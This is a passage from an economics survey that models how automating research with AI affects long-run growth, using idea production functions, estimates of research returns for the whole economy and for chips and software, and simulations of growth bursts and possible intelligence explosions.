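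The two explanations differ in what happens when research effort changes suddenly. Suppose growth is steady at 2 per cent, the ratio is 1/3, and research effort doubles overnight, then keeps growing at its old rate. Knowledge eventually ends up 26 per cent higher than it would have been, whatever λ is. If λ is 1, growth jumps to 4 per cent and half of that gain arrives within 9 years. If λ is 1/3, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent and half the gain takes 32 years. To tell these cases apart, economists would need large, sudden changes in research effort that were unrelated to how promising research looked at the time, and those are rare.

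The distinction matters most if research effort stops growing, because the damping coefficient then equals β, and the American record fits β values of 1 and 3 equally well.

The estimate also depends on how A is measured. Bloom and colleagues measure it as total factor productivity, whereas in most of the models above it is the productivity of labour. If capital's share of income is one third, a 1 per cent rise in labour productivity corresponds to a rise of only two thirds of a per cent in total factor productivity. Converting the estimate to labour productivity therefore lowers β from 3.1 to about 2.1 and raises the ratio from 1/3 to about 1/2. The spillover changes from −2 to about −1. Most of this literature still uses the ratio of 1/3.

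### Patents and firm growth

Some economists doubt that research has become less productive. As the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), Teresa Fort and four co-authors followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. They separated the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth, which Bloom and colleagues had combined. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in labour productivity stayed fairly steady.

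If neither step got worse, growth should have risen with research. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay about the same research, attributes the shortfall to trends common to all firms, which lowered growth whatever ideas a firm had. The research does not identify these trends. EIG suggests that ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to others, that a slower-growing workforce has led to fewer start-ups, and that large firms use political connections to keep out competitors. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might be "harder to sell" rather than harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also use Census Bureau data to argue that ideas are not getting harder to find.

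These findings weaken the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but they challenge the estimate of β less than they seem to. The amount of progress in a patent varies, and firms may now patent smaller steps. More importantly, comparing firms measures how much each gains from its own ideas relative to the others. Much of the benefit of research goes to everybody, as Romer's widget example shows. If each new idea now helps other firms less than it used to, growth falls for all firms, and the fall appears in their common trend rather than in the differences between them. A firm's idea may also take customers from a rival without adding much to total output.

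The American totals look the same whether ideas have become harder to find or are plentiful but spread slowly, but the cause still matters for what AI could achieve. More research can make up for ideas being harder to find. If the problem is that ideas spread slowly, many new ones from AI may do little until firms get better at using each other's discoveries.

### More products instead of harder ideas

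Bloom and colleagues studied single products to test Young's argument that research effort spreads over more product lines. In 2025 Philippe Aghion and co-authors replied that the results do not refute fully endogenous theory. Trammell (2025) summarises their argument in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. The number of product lines can stay proportional to population even if each product gets harder to improve, provided that entrepreneurs then replace it with a new product that still has room for improvement. Researchers who followed one product over its whole life would see research productivity fall, even while the economy grew at a constant rate with constant research effort per line.

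The reply is sound but doesn't fully explain the totals, because research effort grew much faster than population. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the American population rose about 2.4-fold and research effort rose 23-fold. If the number of product lines rose only in proportion to population, effort per line rose nearly tenfold, and growth should have accelerated. For growth not to accelerate, the number of lines has to rise with research effort rather than with population.

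Trammell raises a different objection, which he says nobody in the literature had noticed. If growth in each product depends on the number of researchers per product, society could speed it up by making fewer products. Suppose that 100 researchers work on 100 products and each product improves by 2 per cent a year. If society drops half of the products and keeps all the researchers, the remaining 50 improve by 4 per cent a year. If the lost variety is worth 20 per cent of output, the extra growth makes up for it in about 11 years, and people are better off from then on.

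Society can halve the range again. The 25 remaining products then improve by 8 per cent a year, and the extra growth makes up for the second loss in under 6 years. A third halving makes up for its loss in under 3. Trammell finds that in nearly all of these models, shrinking the range fast enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Nobody could do this literally, because the range cannot shrink below one product and researchers take time to retrain. But even a modest version would be enormously valuable, and any country, or perhaps even a large firm, could have tried it long ago.

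Young's original model escapes this conclusion because extra researchers on the same product achieve very little in it, so society would gain nothing by concentrating them. Other models avoid the need for exact parameter values, which Jones had criticised, but Trammell thinks they make the problem of excess variety worse. A defender of the theory could also accept the conclusion and argue that growth has been that inefficient because inventors need a new product of their own to make money. Trammell finds this much less plausible, and it is hard to believe that nobody would have noticed such large gains.

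He still does not dismiss the theory. His best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per unit of research, and he gives some weight to the many growth theorists who disagree. He also mentions two explanations that belong to neither school. Dinopoulos and Syropoulos suggested in 2007 that a larger population puts more effort into rent-seeking, which means competing for existing wealth instead of creating more. Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur who helped found the "progress studies" movement, suggested in 2019 that red tape and cultural changes have made researchers less productive. If either is right, part of the measured β reflects institutions that people could reform.

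### Whether growth is already sub-exponential

Some economists have looked only at income and asked whether it grows exponentially. Groth and colleagues fitted their formula for regular growth to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, where growth was 2.3 per cent in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, where it was 12.4 per cent.

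With these numbers, the formula gives growth fifty years later of 1.9 per cent in the United Kingdom and 1.3 per cent in Germany. Income would have risen almost threefold in the United Kingdom and fivefold in Germany. Groth and colleagues call the fit remarkable, but they do not claim it is better than that of a model in which growth slows to a constant rate above zero.

That alternative is serious because much of Europe was rebuilding after the war and adopting technology that American firms already used. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of the income of a leader that grows by 2 per cent a year, and each year closes 3 per cent of the remaining gap, measured in logarithms. Its growth rate would start at 6.2 per cent and fall to 2.9 per cent after 50 years. Fitting the formula to those two rates would give a damping coefficient of about 0.36 and might suggest that growth will fall towards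 zero, when it would actually settle at 2 per cent. This explanation would also lead us to expect Germany's high coefficient and the United Kingdom's low one, since Germany had much more catching up to do.

The same objection applies to a study of 18 mature economies that the physicist Mark Buchanan described in a column in The Edge Financial Daily (2016). European economists and statisticians compared linear and exponential models of GDP per person from 1960 to 2013. The linear model, in which income rises by a constant amount each year, fitted better in all but two countries, where the exponential model was only barely better. The researchers began in 1960 to avoid the effects of the war, but several European countries were still well behind the United States then. Catching up cannot, however, explain the result for the United States.

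Like the other regular growth paths, a straight line cannot be extended far into the past. American income per person roughly tripled between 1960 and 2013, so the line would reach zero in the early 1930s.

In *Additive Growth*, a 2022 working paper, Thomas Philippon argued that new ideas add to total factor productivity instead of multiplying it, and that a constant yearly gain fits American data since the Second World War, and data from many other countries, better than a constant percentage. Over longer periods, he allowed for a few breaks at which the yearly gain becomes larger, including one in the United States around 1930. Income per person can still rise by growing amounts in his model, because people accumulate capital as productivity improves. If capital's share of income is one third, output per worker rises in proportion to productivity to the power of 1.5, so the damping coefficient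 for output per worker is two thirds.

If Philippon is right that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year, the spillover φ must be negative, whatever λ is. Research effort has risen greatly, and if φ were 0 or above, the extra research would have raised the yearly gain and the added knowledge would not have reduced it. The yearly gain in labour productivity does rise, and on that measure the same record makes φ negative if λ is above about 0.2. These results assume that research has not just spread over more products.

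The long American record is harder to reconcile with linear growth. If income per person had grown by 2 per cent in the first year after 1850 and then gained the same amount every year, it would have reached about 4 times its 1850 level by 2004. According to Jones's figures, it reached 18 times that level. Trammell and Korinek list roughly constant growth of output per person among the "Kaldor facts", regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957 and that have since held up across industrialised countries. Philippon can account for the record with breaks, but over a long period a series of ever steeper lines looks much like an exponential curve. His model does not predict when the next break will come.

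Research effort was rising throughout, however, so steady growth is not evidence that a constant effort would sustain it. Effort is still rising, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the worldwide increase at less than 5 per cent a year. The two theories predict different outcomes if research effort stops rising. If productivity growth started at 1.65 per cent a year, it would halve in about 20 years with a β of 3 and in about 60 years with a β of 1. In a fully endogenous model, it would not slow at all.

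## An economy where AI does the research and people do the production

AI systems already do part of the work of research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents, which write and run software, needed no human help to complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, as the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji found in *Science at the Frontier* (2026) that academic scientists who use ChatGPT use it mostly for reading and writing.

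If AI did all research but producing goods and services still took people, the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many people are willing and able to do research. Ideas, however, would be as hard to find as before. To see which of the two matters more, we can start with a constant population.

### How research input comes to rise with knowledge

In production, capital and labour are still gross complements, so extra capital soon stops helping unless labour becomes more productive. Output is then proportional (∝) to the knowledge stock times the number of workers:

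Y ∝ A · L

In research, machines can replace people completely. The idea production function keeps its form,

g = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

but R now counts machine researchers. If their effective number were fixed, automation would change nothing in the long run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that a fixed population of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth in a semi-endogenous model, just as a fixed population of people cannot. Machine researchers differ from people because their effective number can rise with A.

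If a society spends a constant share of its output on accumulating research machines, it can afford twice as many when output doubles. Output is proportional to the level of technology, A, so the number of research machines, R, is too. Trammell and Korinek derive their result this way in the September 2025 revision of their survey.

It can also do so through augmentation, with no new machines. For example, better software might get twice as much research out of the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies this argument to progress in AI software, because a developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. For software that becomes more capable rather than more efficient, the paper calls the same assumption "potentially questionable". It is hard to know how many ordinary researchers a cleverer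 one is worth.

In both cases R = m · A, where m is a constant. Putting this into the idea production function gives

g = c · A^(−β) · (m · A)^λ = c · m^λ · A^(λ−β)

and since c and m do not change,

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Doubling knowledge therefore affects growth in two ways. It makes ideas harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), and it increases machine research, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ = 1 and β = 3, the first effect cuts growth to an eighth and the second doubles it, so growth falls to a quarter of its previous rate.

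### Explosion, steady growth or slowdown

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with A and growth is hyperbolic. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is below β, growth slows, and it follows the formula for regular growth with a damping coefficient of

d = β − λ

With a fixed human staff, the damping coefficient d was β, so automating research reduces it by λ. The next table shows how many years each of the first three doublings of knowledge takes in the two economies when λ is 1 and growth starts at 2 per cent.

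| β | φ | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 41, 59, 83 | 29, 21, 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 50, 100, 200 | 35, 35, 35 |
| 2 | −1 | 75, 300, 1,200 | 50, 100, 200 |
| 3 | −2 | 117, 933, 7,467 | 75, 300, 1,200 |

In the top row, automation makes growth speed up instead of slowing down, and output becomes infinite in year 100. In the bottom row, automation makes much less difference. Machines raise knowledge to 2.2 times its starting level in a century, compared with 1.9 times for a fixed human staff, and growth has slowed to 0.4 per cent a year by then.

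Knowledge still has no ceiling in the bottom row, for the same reason as with a fixed human staff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes diminishing returns in these models as "scale-free", meaning that a doubling of knowledge makes the next idea harder to find by the same factor whether A is 100 or 100 million. It concludes that diminishing returns alone cannot stop A from rising.

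This result follows from the equation and may not hold in the real world. Trammell and Korinek point out that if only a finite number of technologies exist, β must eventually rise without limit, and growth then stops. Nobody has measured β at knowledge levels far above today's, so the claim that knowledge has no ceiling is an extrapolation from the past century or so.

The result also assumes that society keeps a constant share of its machines in research. If λ is 1 and the spillover is negative, a planner who discounts the future would eventually end research, as with human researchers. Suppose one machine in ten does research, capital earns a third of income and the discount rate is 1 per cent. In the economy with β = 3 and 2 per cent initial growth, research ends when knowledge reaches about 6 times its starting level. This ceiling is higher than the 2.7 times in the matching economy with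 human researchers, mainly because the number of machines grows along with A.

### Why the sign of the spillover matters

Since β is 1 − φ, the exponent λ − β equals φ + λ − 1, which is φ when λ is 1. Growth then slows towards zero if the spillover φ is negative, is exponential if φ is zero, and explodes if φ is positive. With a fixed human staff the dividing line was at φ = 1, so automation moves it to 0.

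At φ = 0, each machine finds the same number of ideas a year however much is already known. When knowledge doubles, the number of machines doubles too, so they find twice as many new ideas a year and knowledge keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If φ is negative, each machine finds fewer ideas a year as knowledge grows, so twice as many machines find less than twice as many ideas, and the growth rate falls.

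If machines duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1 and the dividing line is at φ = 1 − λ. With λ = ½, growth slows for any φ below ½. At φ = 0.3, for example, it slows with a damping coefficient of 0.2, even though each discovery makes the next one easier. So growth can slow without a negative spillover, as it can with human researchers, but over a narrower range of φ.

Growth slows if the returns ratio, λ/β, is below 1. The estimates from American data are 1/3 before the correction for researchers' ability and 3/5 after it. Trammell and Korinek conclude from the lower estimate that automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population, let alone make growth explosive.

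How quickly growth slows depends on λ as well as on the ratio. At a ratio of 1/3, the damping coefficient is 2λ. With growth starting at 2 per cent a year, knowledge after a century would be 2.2 times its starting level if λ is 1, 3 times if λ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if λ is 0.2. The American record is consistent with all three values of λ.

There are also two reasons to think the ratio for machines is higher than 1/3. First, the correction for ability seems appropriate, since copies of an AI model are all equally able. Second, A measures labour productivity here, and converting the ratio to that measure raises it from 1/3 to about 1/2. If the estimate of 3/5 needs the same conversion, it becomes 0.9. With λ = 1, growth would then take 450 years to fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, so within a lifetime it would be hard to distinguish from exponential growth.

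Trammell and Korinek add that λ may be higher for machines. Human researchers have separate brains and can exchange thoughts only slowly, whereas a bigger budget for machine research can pay for one larger system instead of many small ones. How much this helps depends on why research productivity fell in the past. Suppose people duplicated a lot of work, with λ = 1/3 and β = 1. Machines that avoided all duplication would raise λ to 1, which is enough for exponential growth. But if people had λ = 1 and β = 3, there was no duplication to remove, and λ would have to reach 3 for the same result. Doubling research input would then have to produce eight times as many ideas, which is hard to believe.

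### When machines become both more numerous and better

Accumulation and augmentation could happen together. If the number of research machines doubles whenever A doubles, and each machine also gets twice as much done, research input rises fourfold. R is then proportional to A², and

g ∝ A^(2λ−β)

Growth now explodes if the returns ratio is above 1/2, instead of above 1. The following figures are calculated from this formula, with λ set to 1 and initial growth to 2 per cent, and are not a published forecast.

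| Returns ratio | β | Exponent 2λ − β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | −1 | the same absolute gain every year |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0 | exponential growth at 2% |
| 3/5 | 1.67 | 0.33 | explosion, infinite in year 150 |

Knowledge triples in a century if the ratio is 1/3, but if it is 3/5, the first doubling takes 31 years and each later one takes about a fifth less time than the one before. The lower of the two estimates from American data therefore implies slowing growth, and the higher implies accelerating growth. Converting to labour productivity moves the lower estimate almost exactly to the threshold between the two.

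The two channels probably would not both work at full strength, partly because some improvements would be counted twice. A better statistical method makes an AI researcher more productive, but it would do the same for a human one, so the estimates of β already include such improvements. Only improvements that could not also have helped human researchers should count as extra augmentation. Software that runs two AI researchers on a chip that used to run one would count, because no past discovery has let one human brain do the work of two people. But such software is only part of what A measures, and it may not improve at the same rate as the rest.

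Research may also need information that better software cannot supply. Trammell and Korinek suggest that productivity improvements depend partly on learning by doing. If the information that comes from ordinary work is a gross complement to research effort, a shortage of it would eventually limit even a vast number of brilliant virtual researchers. The economy produces more of this information only as output grows, so the input that limits research would rise with A, not A². The single-channel case would then describe long-run growth better, even if growth looked faster at first.

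### Population still matters in the long run

If the workforce grows, growth need not fall to zero. Let n be the growth rate of the workforce. Output, and with it the number of research machines, then grows at g + n. For the growth rate of knowledge to stay constant, the extra research must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so

λ · (g + n) = β · g

and therefore

g = n · λ/(β − λ)

This is Trammell and Korinek's formula for an economy that automates only research, and it holds when λ is below β. With human researchers, the growth rate was n · λ/β. If λ/β is 1/3, automation raises long-run growth from a third of population growth to half of it. The increase comes from a feedback that gets weaker with each round. Population growth of 1 per cent gives knowledge growth of 1/3 of a per cent. That allows 1/3 of a per cent more machines each year, which add another 1/9 of a per cent to knowledge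 growth, and so on, to a total of 1/2 of a per cent.

The feedback becomes much stronger as the ratio approaches 1. The table shows long-run growth in output per person when population grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Returns ratio | People do the research | Machines do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1/2 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |

The last row shows that raising the ratio from 3/5 to 0.9 multiplies growth by 1.5 if people do the research and by 6 if machines do.

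This feedback works even if research is only partly automated. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) modelled research that uses both capital and scientists. They showed that the long-run growth rate rises if AI makes research depend more on capital without reducing the contribution of scientists too much. This happens because faster growth leads to faster investment but does not make the labour force grow faster. For example, if λ = 1, β = 3, population grows by 1 per cent, and capital and scientists contribute equally to research, long-run growth is 0.4 per cent. It would be 0.33 per cent if only humans did research and 0.5 per cent if research were fully automated.

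A shrinking population has a more drastic effect because it creates a ceiling on knowledge. Fewer workers produce less output from the same knowledge, so the economy can build fewer research machines than it otherwise could. With λ = 1, β = 3, initial growth of 2 per cent and a workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year, knowledge never rises above 2.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.9 times if the researchers were human. Even with automated research, growth still depends on population as long as production needs people and the machines must come out of their output.

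### A burst of growth at the start

So far growth has always started at 2 per cent, but automation itself could make it jump. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of chips made by Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, could run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of these chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, it grows tenfold in under three years.

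Research effort could therefore rise very quickly even if only a small part of this computing power went into research. Trammell and Korinek also note that information processing equipment accounts for less than 2 per cent of American GDP, so spending on it could rise a lot. The burst ends because that share cannot rise for ever. In this economy, people also have to build the chips.

Suppose that automation makes research input ten times as large overnight, and that research input then rises in proportion to A. If λ = 1 and β = 3, growth jumps from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. Knowledge follows the same path as before but ten times as fast, so its first doubling takes 7½ years instead of 75 and its second takes 30 instead of 300. Growth is back down to 2 per cent after about 22 years, when knowledge is 3.2 times its starting level, and falls to 0.5 per cent after a century.

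If λ is ½ and the ratio is still 1/3, growth jumps only to 6.3 per cent. It falls back to 2 per cent after 34 years, when knowledge is again 3.2 times its starting level. The ratio therefore determines how much knowledge grows before growth returns to normal, and λ determines how quickly this happens. If firms adopt AI researchers gradually, growth peaks at a lower rate and the burst lasts longer.

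A burst like this could easily look like the start of an explosion. A rise in growth from 2 to 20 per cent over a few years would show that research input had grown very fast, but not whether λ is above β. That evidence would come once the research budget had stopped rising as a share of output.

The AI industry may already be speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis of the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent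 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

These figures measure one company's progress on AI models, not growth in A for a whole economy. AI also still does badly at some complete research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human authors' improvement. The test covers only one invention, but it is closer to what full automation would require than a task that takes a few hours.

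Trammell and Korinek think the burst might not be temporary in practice, because faster research would also lead sooner to machines that can do people's work in production. With such machines, growth would no longer depend on the number of workers.

### An earlier test with American numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024) simulated the effect of AI on research using parameter values for the United States. In their main model, people still do the research. One research sector produces ordinary knowledge, which makes workers more productive, and the other produces AI algorithms. Each sector's knowledge makes researchers in the other more effective.

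Almeida and colleagues took β for ordinary knowledge as 3.1, from the study by Bloom and colleagues, and β for algorithms as 0.4, based on the computer chip industry. They set λ to 0.8 in both sectors and let the number of researchers grow by 1 per cent a year. From any starting point, growth then settles at 1.6 per cent a year for ordinary knowledge and 5.2 per cent for algorithms. They stress that this is not an explosion, but the effect is still large, since with the same parameters and no help from AI, ordinary knowledge would grow by only 0.26 per cent a year.

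In this model, both returns ratios determine whether growth explodes. A 1 per cent rise in algorithms eventually raises ordinary knowledge by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in ordinary knowledge eventually raises algorithms by 0.8/0.4, or 2 per cent. The product of the two is 0.52, so each round of feedback is about half as large as the one before, and growth settles down. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would explode.

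The value of 0.4 therefore matters. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate of β for chips is 0.2, which would double the second ratio to 4 and raise the product to 1.03. Growth would then explode, though very slowly at first. This makes the conclusion that an explosion needs "very specific and perhaps unlikely" parameter values less secure than it seems. However, chips may be a poor guide to how hard it is to find better algorithms.

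Almeida and colleagues also simulated the path to the long run, using official projections in which American population growth falls below zero during this century. AI knowledge at first grows far faster than its long-run rate, but only for about ten years. Growth in both kinds of knowledge then slows, and by the end of the simulation ordinary knowledge grows by 2.6 per cent a year and AI knowledge by 9 per cent. With another set of parameter values, in which existing knowledge helps research in both sectors, the overshoot is smaller but lasts longer. In both simulations, population growth eventually determines how fast knowledge grows, as it does in Trammell and Korinek's formula.

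Almeida and colleagues report long-run growth of −1.6 per cent in ordinary knowledge when the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Their equations cannot produce negative growth, because researchers always find some new ideas and no knowledge becomes obsolete. Growth would instead fall towards zero, fast enough for knowledge to approach a ceiling.

In January 2024, they set aside AI that could do all of a person's work as "science fiction". Their main simulation therefore tests what happens when AI helps a limited number of human researchers, not what happens when the number of researchers can grow with output.

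### If growth is fully endogenous

This all assumes that β is above 0. In Romer's model β is 0 and λ is 1, so λ is greater than β and automated research leads to an explosion. If growth starts at 2 per cent, output becomes infinite after 50 years.

Later fully endogenous theories have to explain why growth did not accelerate when the number of researchers rose. Whatever prevented acceleration then might also prevent it when machines do the research. Trammell and Korinek describe two such obstacles.

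Researchers may be unable to speed up progress much by working in parallel, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the last. If so, growth rises with research input but can never exceed some maximum. Suppose the maximum is 3 per cent a year, growth is 2 per cent today, and doubling research closes 40 per cent of the gap to the maximum. Doubling research would then raise growth to 2.4 per cent, and even a million times as many researchers would leave it below 3 per cent. Automation would raise growth close to its maximum and keep it there, without an explosion or a slowdown.

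However, the maximum could rise as technology improves if larger and faster computers let AI systems do in one integrated effort what people must do in separate steps. Growth would then depend on how fast the maximum rises, and Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about this today.

The other obstacle is that a firm that invents a better product profits from it only until a rival improves on it. If AI made inventions arrive faster and faster, each one would be profitable for a shorter and shorter time, until firms no longer had a reason to pay for research. Automation can even reduce growth. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, an invention takes two stages and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the time for which firms profit from success in the other stage, so they invest less in it and growth falls overall.

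Many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research and still predict constant growth, so replacing researchers with machines changes little in them. Growth in these models is limited by the way firms earn money from inventions, not by a lack of researchers. A government could get round this limit by paying for research directly or by rewarding inventors with prizes. Faster growth would be technically possible in such an economy, but whether it happened would depend on who paid for the machines.

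## An economy where AI research improves AI itself

The argument for a slowdown has so far used returns to research measured for a whole economy, where β is about 3. But AI depends mainly on computer chips and software, where ideas seem to get harder to find much more slowly. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 0.2, which gives a returns ratio (λ/β) of 5 if λ is 1, compared with 1/3 for the American economy. If machines did the research in such a field, and each advance provided more or better machines, the ratio would be far above the threshold of 1 at which growth explodes.

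The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many people now call this process recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion.

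### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with separate research sectors for software, hardware and general technology, each with its own knowledge stock and difficulty parameter. Two kinds of feedback connect the sectors. In the technological loop, better software and chips make research more productive in every sector that uses AI. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

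Whether growth explodes depends on a square matrix with one entry for each pair of sectors. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly flow of new ideas in the first sector rises when knowledge in the second rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above 1, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. With only one sector, whose research input rises in proportion to its own knowledge, the matrix has a single entry, φ + λ, so the condition is again that λ is above β.

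The condition is also simple if all sectors draw on the same pool of machine research. Suppose the pool grows in proportion to the efficiency of software, the efficiency of chips and the money available for chips, and that this money rises with general technology. Suppose also that if machines do 5 per cent of a sector's research, 1 per cent more machine research raises that sector's research input by 0.05 per cent. Each sector's contribution to the feedback is then its returns ratio times its automated share, and growth explodes if the contributions add up to more than 1.

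The next table gives this sum for a software ratio of 0.83, at the low end of published estimates, and a general technology ratio of 1/3. The figures illustrate the mechanism and are not Davidson and colleagues' calibration.

| Share of research that machines do | Sum if the chip ratio is 5 | Sum if the chip ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of software, nothing else | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| All of software, 5% elsewhere | 1.10 | 0.90 |
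| 20% in every sector | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| 50% in every sector | 3.08 | 1.08 |

In this example, software alone is not enough to cause an explosion, but adding a little automation in chip research is enough if the chip ratio is 5. When all areas of research are automated equally, the threshold for an explosion is 16 per cent of research if the chip ratio is 5 and 46 per cent if it is 1. General technology contributes little in either case.

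In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produce infinite output within six years. They also find that tasks machines cannot yet do don't prevent this, as long as automation advances fast enough. In monetary terms, growth explodes if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same researchers in World Commerce Review.

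### How high the returns are for chips and software

The chip ratio of 5 is the growth of transistors per chip divided by the growth of chip research. That figure is based on counting all of the progress as the work of chip researchers, but they also used better lenses, chemicals and machine tools, and designed new chips on faster computers. If advances from elsewhere accounted for half of the growth in transistors, the ratio for chip research would be 2.5. That is still well above 1, but the rest of the progress would depend on fields with lower returns.

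The usual measure of software progress is how much less computing power a program needs to reach the same performance. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected these measurements for several areas of machine learning and computer science in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought. For each field, they divided the growth in efficiency by the growth in the number of researchers and got ratios between about 1 and 4. They concluded that software progress would probably keep accelerating once AI did all of the research, even if the number of chips stayed the same.

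Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers instead of researchers. Their central estimates of the ratio are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, both with wide ranges. Their second method used OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew about threefold, so the ratio is just under 1.

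These inputs leave out much of the relevant research. Language models use ideas from computer vision, and OpenAI uses ideas from universities. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at the AI companies. If so, including academic research would lower the growth of research input and raise the ratio. For chips, outside ideas lowered the ratio because they counted as a separate source of progress, not as part of the research effort. Neither treatment is obviously right, and the choice can move an estimate across the threshold.

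A more serious problem is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and better software does not add chips. If experiments account for two thirds of research input and their number stays fixed, doubling the number of machine researchers raises research input by only 26 per cent. Ho and Whitfill calculate that the relevant ratio is then only a third as large, which puts all their estimates below 1.

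The table below shows what this would mean if λ is 1 and software efficiency initially grows 2.5-fold a year. The figure for chess comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Field and returns ratio | If experiments do not limit research | If fixed experiments have a weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 0.83 | growth rate halves in 5.3 years, after a 30-fold gain | growth rate halves in 1.2 years, after a 2.2-fold gain |
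| Computer vision, 1.26 | infinite in 5.3 years | growth rate halves in 2.4 years, after a 4.5-fold gain |
| Language models, 1.89 | infinite in 2.3 years | growth rate halves in 5.5 years, after a 34-fold gain |

Growth slows in every row of the last column, though software can still improve a great deal first. Automation would probably also make research input jump at the start, which would shorten all of these times.

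Eth and Davidson argue that researchers could get round the limit, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. If the computing power needed for each experiment fell as fast as software improved, the middle column would apply. But some experiments need to be as large as the models they are meant to improve, and those models keep growing. Nobody has settled how well extra researchers can replace extra computing power. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, which would be far more informative than another estimate from the same historical data.

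### Whether research can be done in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a ratio above 1 may not be enough for an explosion, because there may be a limit to how much researchers can speed up progress by working in parallel. Some fully endogenous theories include such a limit, but the usual idea production function does not. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

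Better tools can relax this limit. An accurate simulator, for example, would let the engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology and distinguishes three cases. If this technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the usual condition for an explosion holds. If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research input, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate for ever.

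The estimates can still rule out an explosion with fixed chips and people, if the ratio is below 1. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work. Agents can share code and results much more easily than people can, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### More AI researchers and more capable ones

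All of these estimates treat a better AI system as if it were more of the same researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* questions this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does, which is hard to believe.

The paper separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power delivers on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The paper holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed and treats the tasks as gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 0.61.

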